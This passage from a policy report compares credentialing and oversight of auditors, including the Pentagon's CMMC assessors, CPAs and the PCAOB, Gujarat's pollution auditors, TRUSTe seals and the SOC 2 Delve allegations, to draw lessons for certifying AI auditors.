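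Even this growth looked small compared with the number of contractors. In May 2026, the head of a company that helps contractors told ExecutiveGov that about 100,000 of them would need certification and that roughly 1% had it. Assessors certified another 279 companies in June, a monthly record, according to Summit 7's *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren't Ready*. Certifying 100,000 companies every three years would require almost 2,800 assessments a month, about ten times that record.

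It is less clear whether contractors were already waiting for assessors. Summit 7, which sells compliance services to contractors, says assessment firms had spare capacity because too few contractors were ready. Both accounts could be right, since many companies would have delayed until the certificate became compulsory in November 2026. GAO found that the Pentagon had not decided what to do if there were too few assessors. Officials could issue waivers, but frequent waivers would undermine the programme.

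On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the requirement for outside assessments. Officials cited the shortage of assessors as one reason, according to SecurityWeek, but the main reason was the cost to small businesses. The Pentagon had estimated that a first assessment would cost a small company about $102,000, with $31,000 going to the assessment firm and most of the rest covering the company's own time and preparation. Fixing any security problems would cost extra. More or cheaper assessors would therefore have reduced only part of the total cost.

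The future of the assessors' credential is uncertain. More than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to the Pentagon's review supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The Pentagon's chief information officer also wants less reliance on assessments of a company at a single moment. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. Over a thousand people had qualified as assessors in a market that depended on one government rule, and people who pay for an AI audit credential because of a new law face the same risk.

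CMMC also shows that a credential is useful only if somebody checks who has it. The DoD Inspector General (2025) reviewed 11 assessment firms and found that the accreditation body had authorised four of them without verifying that their quality control leads were certified. A regulator of AI auditors could avoid this lapse fairly cheaply by linking each audit report to a public list of current certificate holders.

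The Cyber AB argues that there is "absolutely no substitute" for third-party verification, though it would lose most of its role if the Pentagon abandoned such verification. As evidence, it reports that its own staff assessed their security less rigorously than the outside assessors who came later. It also complains that assessors rewarded particular wording and formats out of proportion to their value for security.

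The number of certificates is weak evidence of whether CMMC works. The Pentagon could learn more by comparing security breaches at certified contractors with those at similar uncertified contractors, or by having its own experts repeat a sample of assessments. Repeat assessments would also show which assessors had missed something, so the Pentagon could check whether the lead assessors' extra experience had made them more accurate.

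### The software engineering licence that few people wanted

American engineers can become licensed professional engineers by passing two exams and gaining experience. In 2013, NCEES, the council that writes these exams, introduced one for software engineering. Only 81 candidates took it in its first five annual sittings. In April 2017 it had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for chemical engineering, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE, 2018). NCEES withdrew the exam after April 2019.

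Demand was low partly because most software engineers did not need a licence to work. Candidates also had to pass a general engineering exam first, and IEEE-USA InSight noted that many competent software engineers lacked the background for it. ISACA's prerequisites create a similar obstacle for machine-learning engineers who want to take the AAIA. A credential that hardly anyone holds is of little use to employers, though the low numbers do not show that the software exam was a poor test of skill.

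The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing professionals, had opposed licensing software engineers since 1999. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who chaired an ACM task force on licensing, set out the case against it in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002). The task force unanimously concluded that the engineering licence would be neither practical nor effective for people who work on safety-critical software, such as that in medical devices.

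Several of its arguments apply to AI auditors:

- There was no agreed body of knowledge about safety-critical software to examine, and researchers had tested few of the field's methods scientifically.
- NCEES typically took three years to update an exam, which was too slow for computing.
- When demand for workers far exceeds supply, a strict exam is politically unacceptable, so examiners test only for minimal competence. Such an exam would do little to make critical software safer.
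- Candidates who lost marks on subjectively graded questions had brought legal challenges, so NCEES had moved to multiple choice. The task force doubted that such questions could measure skill with safety-critical software.

If two experts can reasonably disagree about whether an audit report deserves to pass, a candidate who fails a practical exam in AI auditing may sue, especially if failure means losing the right to work. The OSCP avoids much of this problem because candidates either obtain the contents of a protected file or do not. An AI audit exam could similarly score candidates on how many known faults they find, though human markers would still need to assess their judgement.

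Other objections are weaker for AI auditors. Most states let engineers work for a company without a licence, so licensing would have missed nearly everyone who writes safety-critical software. AI auditors usually sell their services to other companies, and a licence could cover them all. The task force also warned that a licence would expose software engineers to malpractice suits, which courts had rejected partly because software engineering was not a licensed profession. For auditors, the threat of a lawsuit could be an advantage, because it gives them a reason to be careful. But insurance costs would fall hardest on small firms, and auditors might choose methods that are easy to defend in court over newer, better ones.

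Some computer scientists disagreed with the ACM. Parnas (2002), in *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada*, argued that software had replaced mechanical and electrical parts in aircraft, medical devices and factories, so the reasons for licensing other engineers now applied to the people who wrote the software. This is a good argument that the public needs protection from incompetent software engineers, but it does not show that an exam can identify them.

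The ACM task force suggested alternatives to licensing, including independent inspection of software. An AI audit is such an inspection, so using this alternative for AI still requires a way to identify competent inspectors.

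## How accounting became a licensed profession

Financial auditors, like AI auditors, inspect other people's work for a fee, and have had protected titles for more than a century. In Britain and the United States, accountants formed associations and won those titles before anyone had agreed on detailed rules for an audit. Legal monopolies came later, and outsiders did not regularly inspect American auditors' work until after 2002.

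### British accountants organise

Britain required audits before it had an accounting profession. An 1844 law made joint-stock companies appoint auditors, who were often shareholders with no training in accounts. Parliament dropped the requirement for most companies in 1856 and restored it only in 1900.

The first professional accounting bodies grew out of legal and bankruptcy work. Accountants in Edinburgh obtained a royal charter in 1854. In their petition, they stressed their knowledge of law and their work for the courts, which included managing bankrupt estates. They organised partly because London merchants wanted to change Scottish bankruptcy law in ways that threatened their income from this work. Glasgow's accountants obtained a charter in 1855, and five English societies merged under a royal charter in 1880 to form the body now called ICAEW.

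The charters gave members a title, but anyone could still practise as an accountant, and people whom the chartered societies would not admit set up rival societies. In 1893, a Scottish court stopped members of one rival body from using the letters "CA". Until the late 1940s, almost a century after the Edinburgh charter, most companies could still hire an auditor from outside the recognised bodies.

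Edinburgh's accountants had skills and paying clients before they had a charter. They were skilled mainly in bankruptcy and court work, and the charter helped them defend that business as well as show that they were good at it.

### An American title becomes a licence

New York created the title "certified public accountant" (CPA) in 1896. Only people with a certificate from the state could use the title, but anyone could still work as an auditor, so this was a certification, not yet a licence. The state set an exam but could waive it for established practitioners who applied within a year, so a client could not tell from the title whether its holder had passed the exam.

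The law also limited the certificate to American citizens and people who had declared that they intended to become citizens. This requirement had nothing to do with skill, and it put British chartered accountants competing for American clients at a disadvantage.

Other states soon passed their own laws. According to *Specialization and Regulation* (Law and Kim, 2004), three states had regulated accountants by 1900, 18 more had by 1910, and another 25 had by 1920, for a total of 46 of the 48 states.

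CPA exams differed from state to state. The national institute of accountants offered a common exam from 1917, but some states did not adopt it until the early 1950s. For more than thirty years, accountants could hold the same CPA title whether their state's standards were strict or lenient.

The federal securities laws of 1933 and 1934 guaranteed demand for audits by requiring companies that sold shares to the public to provide audited accounts, and listed companies to do so every year. Most large listed companies already hired auditors, so the laws mainly extended an existing custom. Some in Congress wanted government auditors to do the work, but Arthur Carter, who led New York's CPAs, argued for private auditors at a Senate hearing in 1933. He answered "Our conscience" when Senator Alben Barkley asked who audited them.

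The Securities Act of 1933 accepted audits by any independent public accountant, certified or not. States gradually reserved audits for licensed accountants, so certification, which had been voluntary, became a legal requirement for auditors.

Many other occupations have followed this path. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks et al., 2025) traces the regulation of more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020. States eventually replaced more than half of their certification and registration rules with licensing, and they seldom repealed a licensing requirement. This supports Friedman's view that voluntary certification is often a step towards licensing. California's register of AI auditors could also turn into a licensing system.

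### Whose interests early licensing served

Law and Kim tested whether early licensing helped buyers who could not judge quality or helped practitioners who wanted less competition. They used census data from 1880 to 1930 on eleven occupations, including physicians, engineers and barbers but not accountants.

In a small town, people know which practitioners have a good reputation, but in a city they often have to hire strangers. Law and Kim reasoned that if states license occupations because buyers know too little about practitioners, urban states should do so sooner. Their estimate implies that a state where 70% of people lived in cities had about twice the odds of licensing an occupation in a given decade as a state where 20% did. States also licensed an occupation sooner when it had more members relative to the population.

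This is weak evidence for the buyers' side, because economists have used much the same pattern to support opposite theories. Stigler, for example, expected practitioners concentrated in cities to have more political power.

The results for medicine are more convincing because they include measures of quality. States with stricter medical licensing had lower death rates among infants, mothers and people with appendicitis, whom a competent doctor could often help. Licensing made no significant difference to deaths from cancer, which even the best doctors could not treat at the time. It also did not raise physicians' incomes. Law and Kim concluded that the evidence from this period fits the view that licensing was meant to protect buyers better than the view that it was meant to protect practitioners, though they could not rule out the second motive.

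Many early licences seem to have had little effect. Licensing slowed the growth in the number of architects, dentists, physicians and veterinarians, but not in the other seven occupations. Law and Kim suggest that the requirements for those seven were too weak or that the boards did not enforce them.

According to one theory, engineers needed licensing less than doctors because engineers mostly worked for firms, which could judge their work. It is hard to say what this implies for accountants. Auditors also work for firms, but investors rely on the audit without choosing the auditor or seeing the evidence. If a licence for auditors is to protect anyone, it should protect those investors. Likewise, a licence for AI auditors should protect job applicants and the public, who are in the same position as investors.

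Accountants were one of nine occupations for which Carollo and colleagues knew when practitioners had founded an association in each state. On average, the chance that a state regulated one of these occupations rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years of the association's founding. Practitioners may have founded some associations because they already expected a law, so the associations may not have caused all of this increase.

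The same study found evidence that states licensed occupations partly to protect the public. States were more likely to license occupations whose mistakes could seriously harm consumers, and tended to regulate them earlier. But competition from immigrants also made regulation more likely, which suggests that established workers wanted protection. Both motives are plausible for accountants, since investors needed auditors they could trust and accountants gained from deciding who qualified.

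### Professions compete for work

In *Jurisdictional Conflicts*, the sociologist Andrew Abbott (1986) tried to explain why one group ends up with work that several groups could do. He argued that competition between professions for control of work determines how they develop. His evidence came from complaints about unqualified people doing legal work in England and two American states. American lawyers competed mainly with corporations, while English lawyers competed mainly with the state.

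In the United States, accountants and lawyers fought over income tax work, which requires knowledge of both law and accounts. After many court cases, their national bodies began official meetings in 1937 and reached an agreement in 1944. Abbott found that practitioners tended to ignore such agreements.

*The system of professions*, a review of Abbott's 1988 book of the same name, describes his theory that professions use abstract knowledge to claim new kinds of work. Accountants can describe an AI audit as another exercise in planning, collecting evidence and reporting. A security tester might call the same audit a search for weaknesses, and a machine-learning researcher might call it an experiment. Each description favours the people who offer it. California's special provision for accountants could give them an early advantage in claiming AI audits.

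The review also notes that Abbott's theory can predict where professions will compete but not which will win. The profession that wins may not be the one that does the work best. Accountants could take over most AI audits because company directors already know them, even if machine-learning researchers would find more faults.

### Black accountants and the experience requirement

Many states required CPA candidates to have worked for a practising accountant, which let existing firms decide who could join the profession. *A White-Collar Profession*, Hammond's history of Black CPAs based partly on interviews with them, reports that few white-owned firms employed Black accountants before the 1960s. A Black candidate could therefore know enough to pass the exam but have no way to get the required experience.

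John Cromwell became the first Black CPA in 1921, in New Hampshire, which did not require work experience. It took 45 years for the next 100 Black CPAs to qualify, according to Insight Magazine, published by the Illinois CPA Society. Accounting Today's *Black CPAs who paved the way* reports that Richard Austin, licensed in 1941, met the experience requirement with help from one of his professors. Small Black-owned firms were critical in giving later candidates their experience, according to Accounting+, a campaign that promotes accounting careers.

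The first constitution of the Texas Society of CPAs briefly and explicitly barred minorities (Davis 2015, *The African American Experience*). Experience requirements were only one of several barriers, but they could keep Black accountants out even where no rule mentioned race. Less than 1% of CPAs were Black in 2002, when Hammond's book appeared.

An experience requirement is sensible, but it also makes a license depend on whether a firm will hire the candidate. This may become a bigger problem in accounting now that most states let candidates replace the fifth year of study with a second year of work.

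AI auditing could have a similar problem for a different reason. If only five firms have permission to test the most advanced models, those firms will decide who can gain experience with them. A body that issues credentials could let other candidates qualify by auditing test systems, or pay for supervised placements.

### From peer review to public inspection

By the 1970s, CPAs in every state had to pass the same exam, but auditors still missed large frauds. At Equity Funding, an insurance and investment company that collapsed in 1973, employees had invented tens of thousands of insurance policies. After congressional investigations, the American Institute of CPAs introduced peer review in 1977. Firms that joined the institute's section for auditors of public companies had to let other accountants review their quality controls every three years.

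Peer reviewers understood the work and examined real audits, which the CPA exam could not do. But large firms usually reviewed one another, so a firm that criticised a competitor harshly could expect similar treatment when it was reviewed.

Enron, an energy company that had hidden large debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. A month later its auditor, Arthur Andersen, released a peer review in which Deloitte had found Andersen's quality controls adequate. Reviewers looked at only a sample of audits, so they could have missed a bad one without being lenient. Even so, investors could learn little from the favourable review about whether to trust Andersen's work.

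Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after another Andersen client, WorldCom, admitted to an even larger fraud. The act created the PCAOB to register, inspect and discipline the firms that audit public companies. Only two of the board's five members may be current or former CPAs, whereas state licensing boards have often consisted entirely of practitioners. Auditors kept their state licences, but the public could now also rely on the PCAOB's oversight.

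### What a deficiency means

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least once every three years. Inspectors select some of a firm's audits and check whether the auditors did enough work. The most widely used result is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, named after the section of the inspection report that lists these deficiencies. A Part I.A deficiency means that the firm issued its opinion when it "had not obtained sufficient appropriate audit evidence" to support it.

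An audit can be deficient even when the company's accounts are correct. Suppose an auditor approves a company's figure for goods in a warehouse without adequately checking that they exist. The audit is deficient even if all the goods are there. An auditor can also collect enough evidence to meet the standards and still miss a clever fraud.

Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the rates for the six largest firms:

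| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |

Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reports that inspectors found problems in about half of the audits they examined at eight mid-sized firms in 2024, and in 39% of those they examined across all firms. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the audits of brokerage firms they examined in 2025.

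Licensed accountants were responsible for the audits at all of these firms. In 2023, the deficiency rate was 18% at PwC and 86% at BDO, a difference that a client could not have learned from the auditors' licences. Some of the difference may come from the firms' clients, since a company with poor records is harder to audit.

### Why the rates are hard to interpret

Inspectors select most of the audits they review for apparent risk and only some at random, so the published deficiency rates do not represent all of a firm's audits. Suppose a firm does 200 risky audits, of which 30% are deficient, and 800 ordinary ones, of which 5% are deficient. Overall, 10% of its audits are deficient. If inspectors review 80 risky audits and 20 ordinary ones, they will find deficiencies in about 25 of the 100. If they review 40 risky and 60 ordinary ones the next year, they will find deficiencies in about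 15. The published rate falls from about 25% to 15% even though the firm's work has not changed.

Inspectors also focus on particular parts of an audit and may miss problems in the others. For example, they reviewed Deloitte's work on revenue in 51 of its 64 audits. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) warns that the findings are not a comprehensive assessment. The center represents audit firms, which have an interest in playing down bad results, but its warning is correct.

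Small samples make the deficiency rates for some firms imprecise. Inspectors found deficiencies in 9 of the 27 Grant Thornton audits they reviewed. Even if they had chosen those audits at random, the firm's true rate could plausibly have been from about 17% to 54%.

The Big Four's combined deficiency rate in PCAOB inspections fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that chance alone would produce such an improvement about once in 14,000 times. EY credits its own results to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

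The CLS Blue Sky Blog article questions whether better audits explain the whole change. Earlier trends suggested a rate of 14% to 17%, and the PCAOB did not publish a study of the improvement, though it had published one the year before. Firms see a draft of their report and have 30 days to challenge its findings privately. The article suggests that the board may have removed some findings after such challenges, but calls this speculation.

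Low rates have occurred before, however. The Big Four's combined rate was 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. It rose to 26% by 2022, so the 2025 rate could be partly a return to earlier levels. An outsider cannot tell how much of the change came from better audits, easier cases or more lenient inspectors.

### The PCAOB in 2026

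In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, has since replaced most of the board's members. The PCAOB's budget fell by 9% and its staff by about 5%, according to Canadian Accountant, a trade publication.

Demetrios Logothetis, who became chair of the PCAOB in February 2026, plans to change the inspection programme and a new standard for firms' quality controls, according to *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (Cohn, 2026). In July the board named 12 people to a council on modernising inspections (Bramwell, 2026, *Here's Who's Serving on the PCAOB's Inspections Modernization Council*). It also planned to close the office that represents investors' interests, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026).

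In November the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) created five enforcement units, including one for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). The board's authority covers financial audits, so the new unit is not a regulator of AI auditors.

These changes could make inspections more efficient or more lenient. If inspections become more lenient, the published rates will fall, and readers may think audits have improved. A regulator of AI auditors could reduce this risk by choosing some audits at random every year and publishing those results separately.

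The PCAOB also encourages firms to fix problems quickly by keeping its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for 12 months and publishing them if the firm has not dealt with them by then. In March 2026, it released more of an earlier inspection report because the firm had not dealt with the criticisms in time (PCAOB, 2026). An AI regulator could do the same with weaknesses in an audit firm's tests, as long as publishing them would not help attackers.

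### Accounting rules and AI criteria

An inspector can judge a financial audit because accounting rules define how a company should record a sale, and auditing standards describe the evidence an auditor needs. Auditors can also compare a company's books with records kept by outsiders, such as its bank and suppliers.

AI auditors have few standards comparable to those in accounting. Suppose an auditor tries 5,000 prompts and none gets a model to help with a cyberattack. If the prompts are a random sample of those that users write, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.06% of such prompts would succeed. But attackers do not choose prompts at random, and there is no accepted standard for how many attempts are enough. An inspector could confirm that the auditor ran the test, but not whether it justified the auditor's conclusion about the model.

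Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without independent verification and records made at the time. If developers had to log their safety tests as they ran them, an auditor could check whether they had left out bad results.

Some AI audits already have criteria clear enough for an inspector to check the auditor's work. Anyone with the data can recalculate the impact ratios in a New York City hiring audit. An inspector could also check whether an auditor saw proof that a developer had followed its own safety framework. Since California's registered auditors will have to keep their evidence, the state could begin these inspections without waiting for agreement on how to test models.

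Supporters of early AI credentials can reply that accountants also started without settled rules. New York created the CPA title in 1896, but the profession began issuing authoritative accounting bulletins only in 1939. Auditing standards also improved in response to failures. In 1938, investigators discovered that about $19 million of the $87 million in assets reported by the drug company McKesson & Robbins did not exist. Its auditors had not checked the goods in its warehouses, and accepted practice did not require them to. The profession made such checks standard the following year.

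The profession could respond quickly because it already had committees to write the new rules and members who would follow them. This is a good argument for letting AI auditors organise now, share their methods and publish their mistakes. It does not show that an early credential identifies competent auditors. For more than forty years, investors relied on CPAs who could follow accepted practice and still approve inventory that did not exist.

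Accountants also started with more established methods than AI auditors have. By 1896, merchants had used double-entry bookkeeping for more than four centuries, and a false entry often contradicted another record. AI auditors will probably need more time to develop equally reliable checks, especially because the models keep changing.

Regulators could start outside inspection of AI auditors sooner than it started in accounting. Experts could repeat a sample of the audits, as with the work of the Pentagon's security assessors. This would also show which credentials predict good work before any credential becomes compulsory.

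## Auditor training compared with auditor incentives

Repeating an audit can show that the first auditor got something wrong, but not always whether the auditor lacked skill or wanted to please the client. In Gujarat, India, economists tested the effect of client pressure by changing who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories. False reports fell by about 80%, even though the qualifications required of auditors stayed the same.

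### Gujarat's certified auditors

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution in wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

Auditors needed more specific qualifications than California or Illinois will require of AI auditors. Each team had four members, with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and at least two needed a year's experience in environmental management. The regulator recertified teams every two years and could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row.

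But the factories chose and paid their auditors, and the regulator hardly looked at the reports. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

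### Changing who chose and paid

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers picked about half at random and changed four things for them in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, whatever the report concluded.
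- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the engineers repeated measurements at a sample of factories from both groups. Auditors did not know that anyone might check their work at the old-system factories, so the researchers could see how the auditors normally behaved.

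Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for dust in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors also reported that 73% of factories were at between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the engineers' measurements. Honest errors would have scattered the auditors' figures on both sides of the limit.

Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal under the old system and about 5% under the new one.

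Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in 2010. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when the central fund paid it. So the improvement did not depend on better firms joining the experiment. A firm could still have sent its best team to the factories where engineers might check the work, but all its teams had to meet the same certification requirements.

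A further comparison within firms, also based on the engineers' measurements, gave a result in the same direction, but it used far fewer readings and was not statistically significant.

### Effects on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new system. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

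Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened to close factories or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. An honest AI audit will likewise change little if nobody has to act on a bad result, as in New York City.

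Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues doubted that higher pay alone would have achieved much, because auditors could have kept the extra money and carried on as before. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300.

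The study lasted only two years, and the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. It also covered only measurements that auditors already knew how to take. Two honest AI testers may find different faults in the same system, as the security testers did in Lin and colleagues' study, so a mismatch would not prove that either had lied. Repeat checks would work best on AI audits that use fixed calculations, such as hiring audits, or that let a second tester rerun documented tests on a saved copy of the model.

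### Training and experience in factory audits

In 2012, a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some of whom were trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met an international standard for working conditions that prohibited such hazards. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) cites this case as a reason to study what affects the number of problems auditors report.

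The study covered 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The factories supplied international brands, mostly with goods such as clothes, electronics and toys. Auditors checked for child labour, underpayment, safety hazards and other violations of the brands' codes of conduct.

Teams with more training reported more violations. Short and colleagues measured a team's training by how many of the company's own courses its most-trained member had completed. These courses taught practical skills, such as spotting payrolls that factories had manipulated to hide low wages. The researchers also recorded whether anyone on the team had a graduate degree, but they do not list degrees among the factors linked to more violations.

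More experienced teams also reported more violations, though each extra year made less difference than the one before. Among teams whose members were all about 30 or younger, the estimates imply that the first year of service added about 6% to the number of reported violations and the sixth added about 3%.

All-male teams also reported fewer violations than teams that included women. Auditors told the researchers that most workers in these factories were women, who spoke more openly to female auditors.

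These results support credentials that certify training in finding hidden problems, such as failed tests that an AI developer has left out of its records. They offer much less support for a credential that auditors can renew by attending any ten hours of AI courses.

The evidence is weaker than experimental evidence because the company did not train auditors at random. Auditors who were already more diligent may have taken more courses. The researchers compared audits of the same factory at different times, which controls for lasting differences between factories, but the company might have sent its best-trained team after hearing that conditions had worsened.

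The study also counted violations without checking whether they were real. If a trained team reports 12 violations and an untrained team reports 8, the extra four could be serious hazards, trivial faults or mistakes. In Gujarat, the engineers' measurements showed which reports were accurate.

Short and colleagues also found signs of the conflicts of interest that the Gujarat experiment tried to remove. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand did. The brand nearly always decided who paid, so the difference probably didn't arise because factories with something to hide chose to pay. Teams also reported fewer violations if one of their members had audited the factory before. Returning auditors may have become too friendly with the factory's managers, or kept looking for the problems they already knew about.

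Better incentives can also make training more valuable. Suppose training raises the share of faults that an AI auditor finds from 40% to 60%. If the auditor reports half of what they find, training raises the share of faults that readers learn about from 20% to 30%. If the auditor reports 90%, training raises that share from 36% to 54%, a gain of 18 percentage points instead of 10.

### When untrustworthy people want a credential most

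A credential with weak checks can attract the people buyers should avoid. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications*, studied the privacy seal that TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, gave to websites. Edelman compared the list of certified sites with safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at more complex commercial sites.

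Well-known companies have little need for a seal because customers already trust them. Dubious sites gain more from one because visitors have seen the same seal on legitimate sites. Spence's signalling model requires a credential to cost bad applicants more than good ones, but the seal cost dubious sites about the same as legitimate ones and was worth more to them.

Suppose 300 of 10,000 websites (3%) are untrustworthy. If 10% of the good sites and 30% of the bad ones apply for a seal, the issuer receives 970 good applications and 90 bad ones. If it approves them all, 8.5% of sites with the seal are untrustworthy, compared with 2.3% of the rest. The issuer would have to reject 60 of the 90 bad applicants, and none of the good ones, just to make sites with the seal as trustworthy as the average site.

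TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of these findings. It said that its standards were strict, that 12% of applicants failed on average, and that every certified site had been required to make changes. But a visitor can't tell from a failure rate whether the right applicants failed. TRUSTe could fairly object that SiteAdvisor looked for dangers such as spam and harmful downloads while its own seal concerned privacy, though most visitors probably did not make that distinction.

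In 2014, TRUSTe settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised. Stricter seals can do better. Edelman found that BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat tougher requirements, seemed to have some positive value, though not much.

Edelman points out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that issuers have little reason to be strict if they earn money for each certificate and nothing for rejecting an applicant. ISACA and IAPP avoid part of this problem because they charge for the exam whether or not the candidate passes. Still, an AI audit firm with a strong reputation gains little from a basic certificate, while an unknown firm that does poor work might gain a lot.

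### Card-payment assessors

Companies that handle many card payments must have an assessor check that they meet the card industry's security standard. The companies usually choose and pay the assessor, as AI developers usually do with their auditors. Assessors hold a personal credential that requires training and an exam from an industry council, and they must requalify every year.

Some companies have suffered large data thefts soon after passing a security assessment. Heartland Payment Systems passed one in 2008 and disclosed in January 2009 that intruders had stolen card data from its network. Its chief executive complained that the assessors had given it false assurance. Target said it had been certified as compliant in September 2013, about two months before thieves began stealing the details of 40 million cards.

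Two banks sued the security company Trustwave over the Target theft, alleging that it had assessed Target and missed weaknesses. Trustwave denied the claims and said Target had not outsourced its data security to Trustwave. The banks soon withdrew their suits, so no court decided whether Trustwave had done anything wrong.

These thefts do not prove that the assessors were incompetent or lenient. A company can change its systems the day after an assessment, and thieves can exploit a weakness that the standard does not cover. After the Heartland theft, card industry officials argued that no breached company had been found fully compliant at the time of its breach. This may be true, but investigators who know how the thieves got in can easily find a rule that the company broke. To learn whether an assessor was at fault, they would need to know whether the weakness existed during the assessment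 and whether a competent assessor would have found it.

### The SOC 2 allegations

Many American software companies must show business customers a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor gives an opinion on their security controls. Corporate Compliance Insights explains that the auditor should be independent and licensed, and examine evidence before giving an opinion. Because these audits are slow and expensive, start-ups now sell software that collects the evidence and helps arrange the audit.

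One of them, Delve, charged as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for packages that included a SOC 2 report, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*. In *Delve* (March 2026), the anonymous writer DeepDelver accused the company of faking evidence and writing auditors' conclusions, which "certification mills" then approved without real checks. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes further allegations that some conclusions existed before the audit period had ended and that some reports called controls effective although evidence was missing.

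Delve denies the allegations. According to IANS Research, it says that it does not issue the reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, and that the allegedly fake evidence consisted of standard templates. The Tech (2026) reported that Delve's founders called the accusations "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". The chief executive admitted that Delve "grew too fast and fell short" but rejected claims of fraud, according to Villpress. The company offered its customers new audits. Accorp, an audit firm involved in the dispute, denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate.

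The start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its network, and Inc. reports that several clients announced they were moving to competitors. Neither fact proves the allegations, since Y Combinator and the clients may have acted only to protect their own reputations.

If the allegations are true, a harder exam for auditors would have done little good, because the auditors allegedly approved work they had not done. Checking their licences might have helped if some of them had none. The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, said in a notice quoted on the blog of a company called Lema that it would act against members if auditors had broken professional standards, lacked a licence or failed to enrol in peer review.

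Peer review still happens only every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), and Lema points out that a new firm can sell reports before its first review. Even during a review, a reviewer who reads only one report may not notice that the firm copied it from another client's.

In May 2026, the AICPA warned peer reviewers about firms whose SOC 2 reports, risk assessments and tests were identical for different clients. It did not name Delve. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that, when the risk seems high, reviewers should often select about five audits led by different partners and compare the reports. They should also ask whether the auditors could realistically have done the work in the time they took.

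AI regulators could copy this check cheaply. Outsiders will also be able to look for suspicious similarities in the redacted reports published under Illinois's law. Some wording will be the same for good reasons, but two different AI systems should rarely need exactly the same tests.

### What a personal credential can fix

When a client chooses and pays its auditor, a personal credential can help mainly by raising the share of faults the auditor finds, if earning the credential requires useful practice, and by giving the auditor something to lose by lying. But it cannot stop the client from hiring the most lenient person who holds it.

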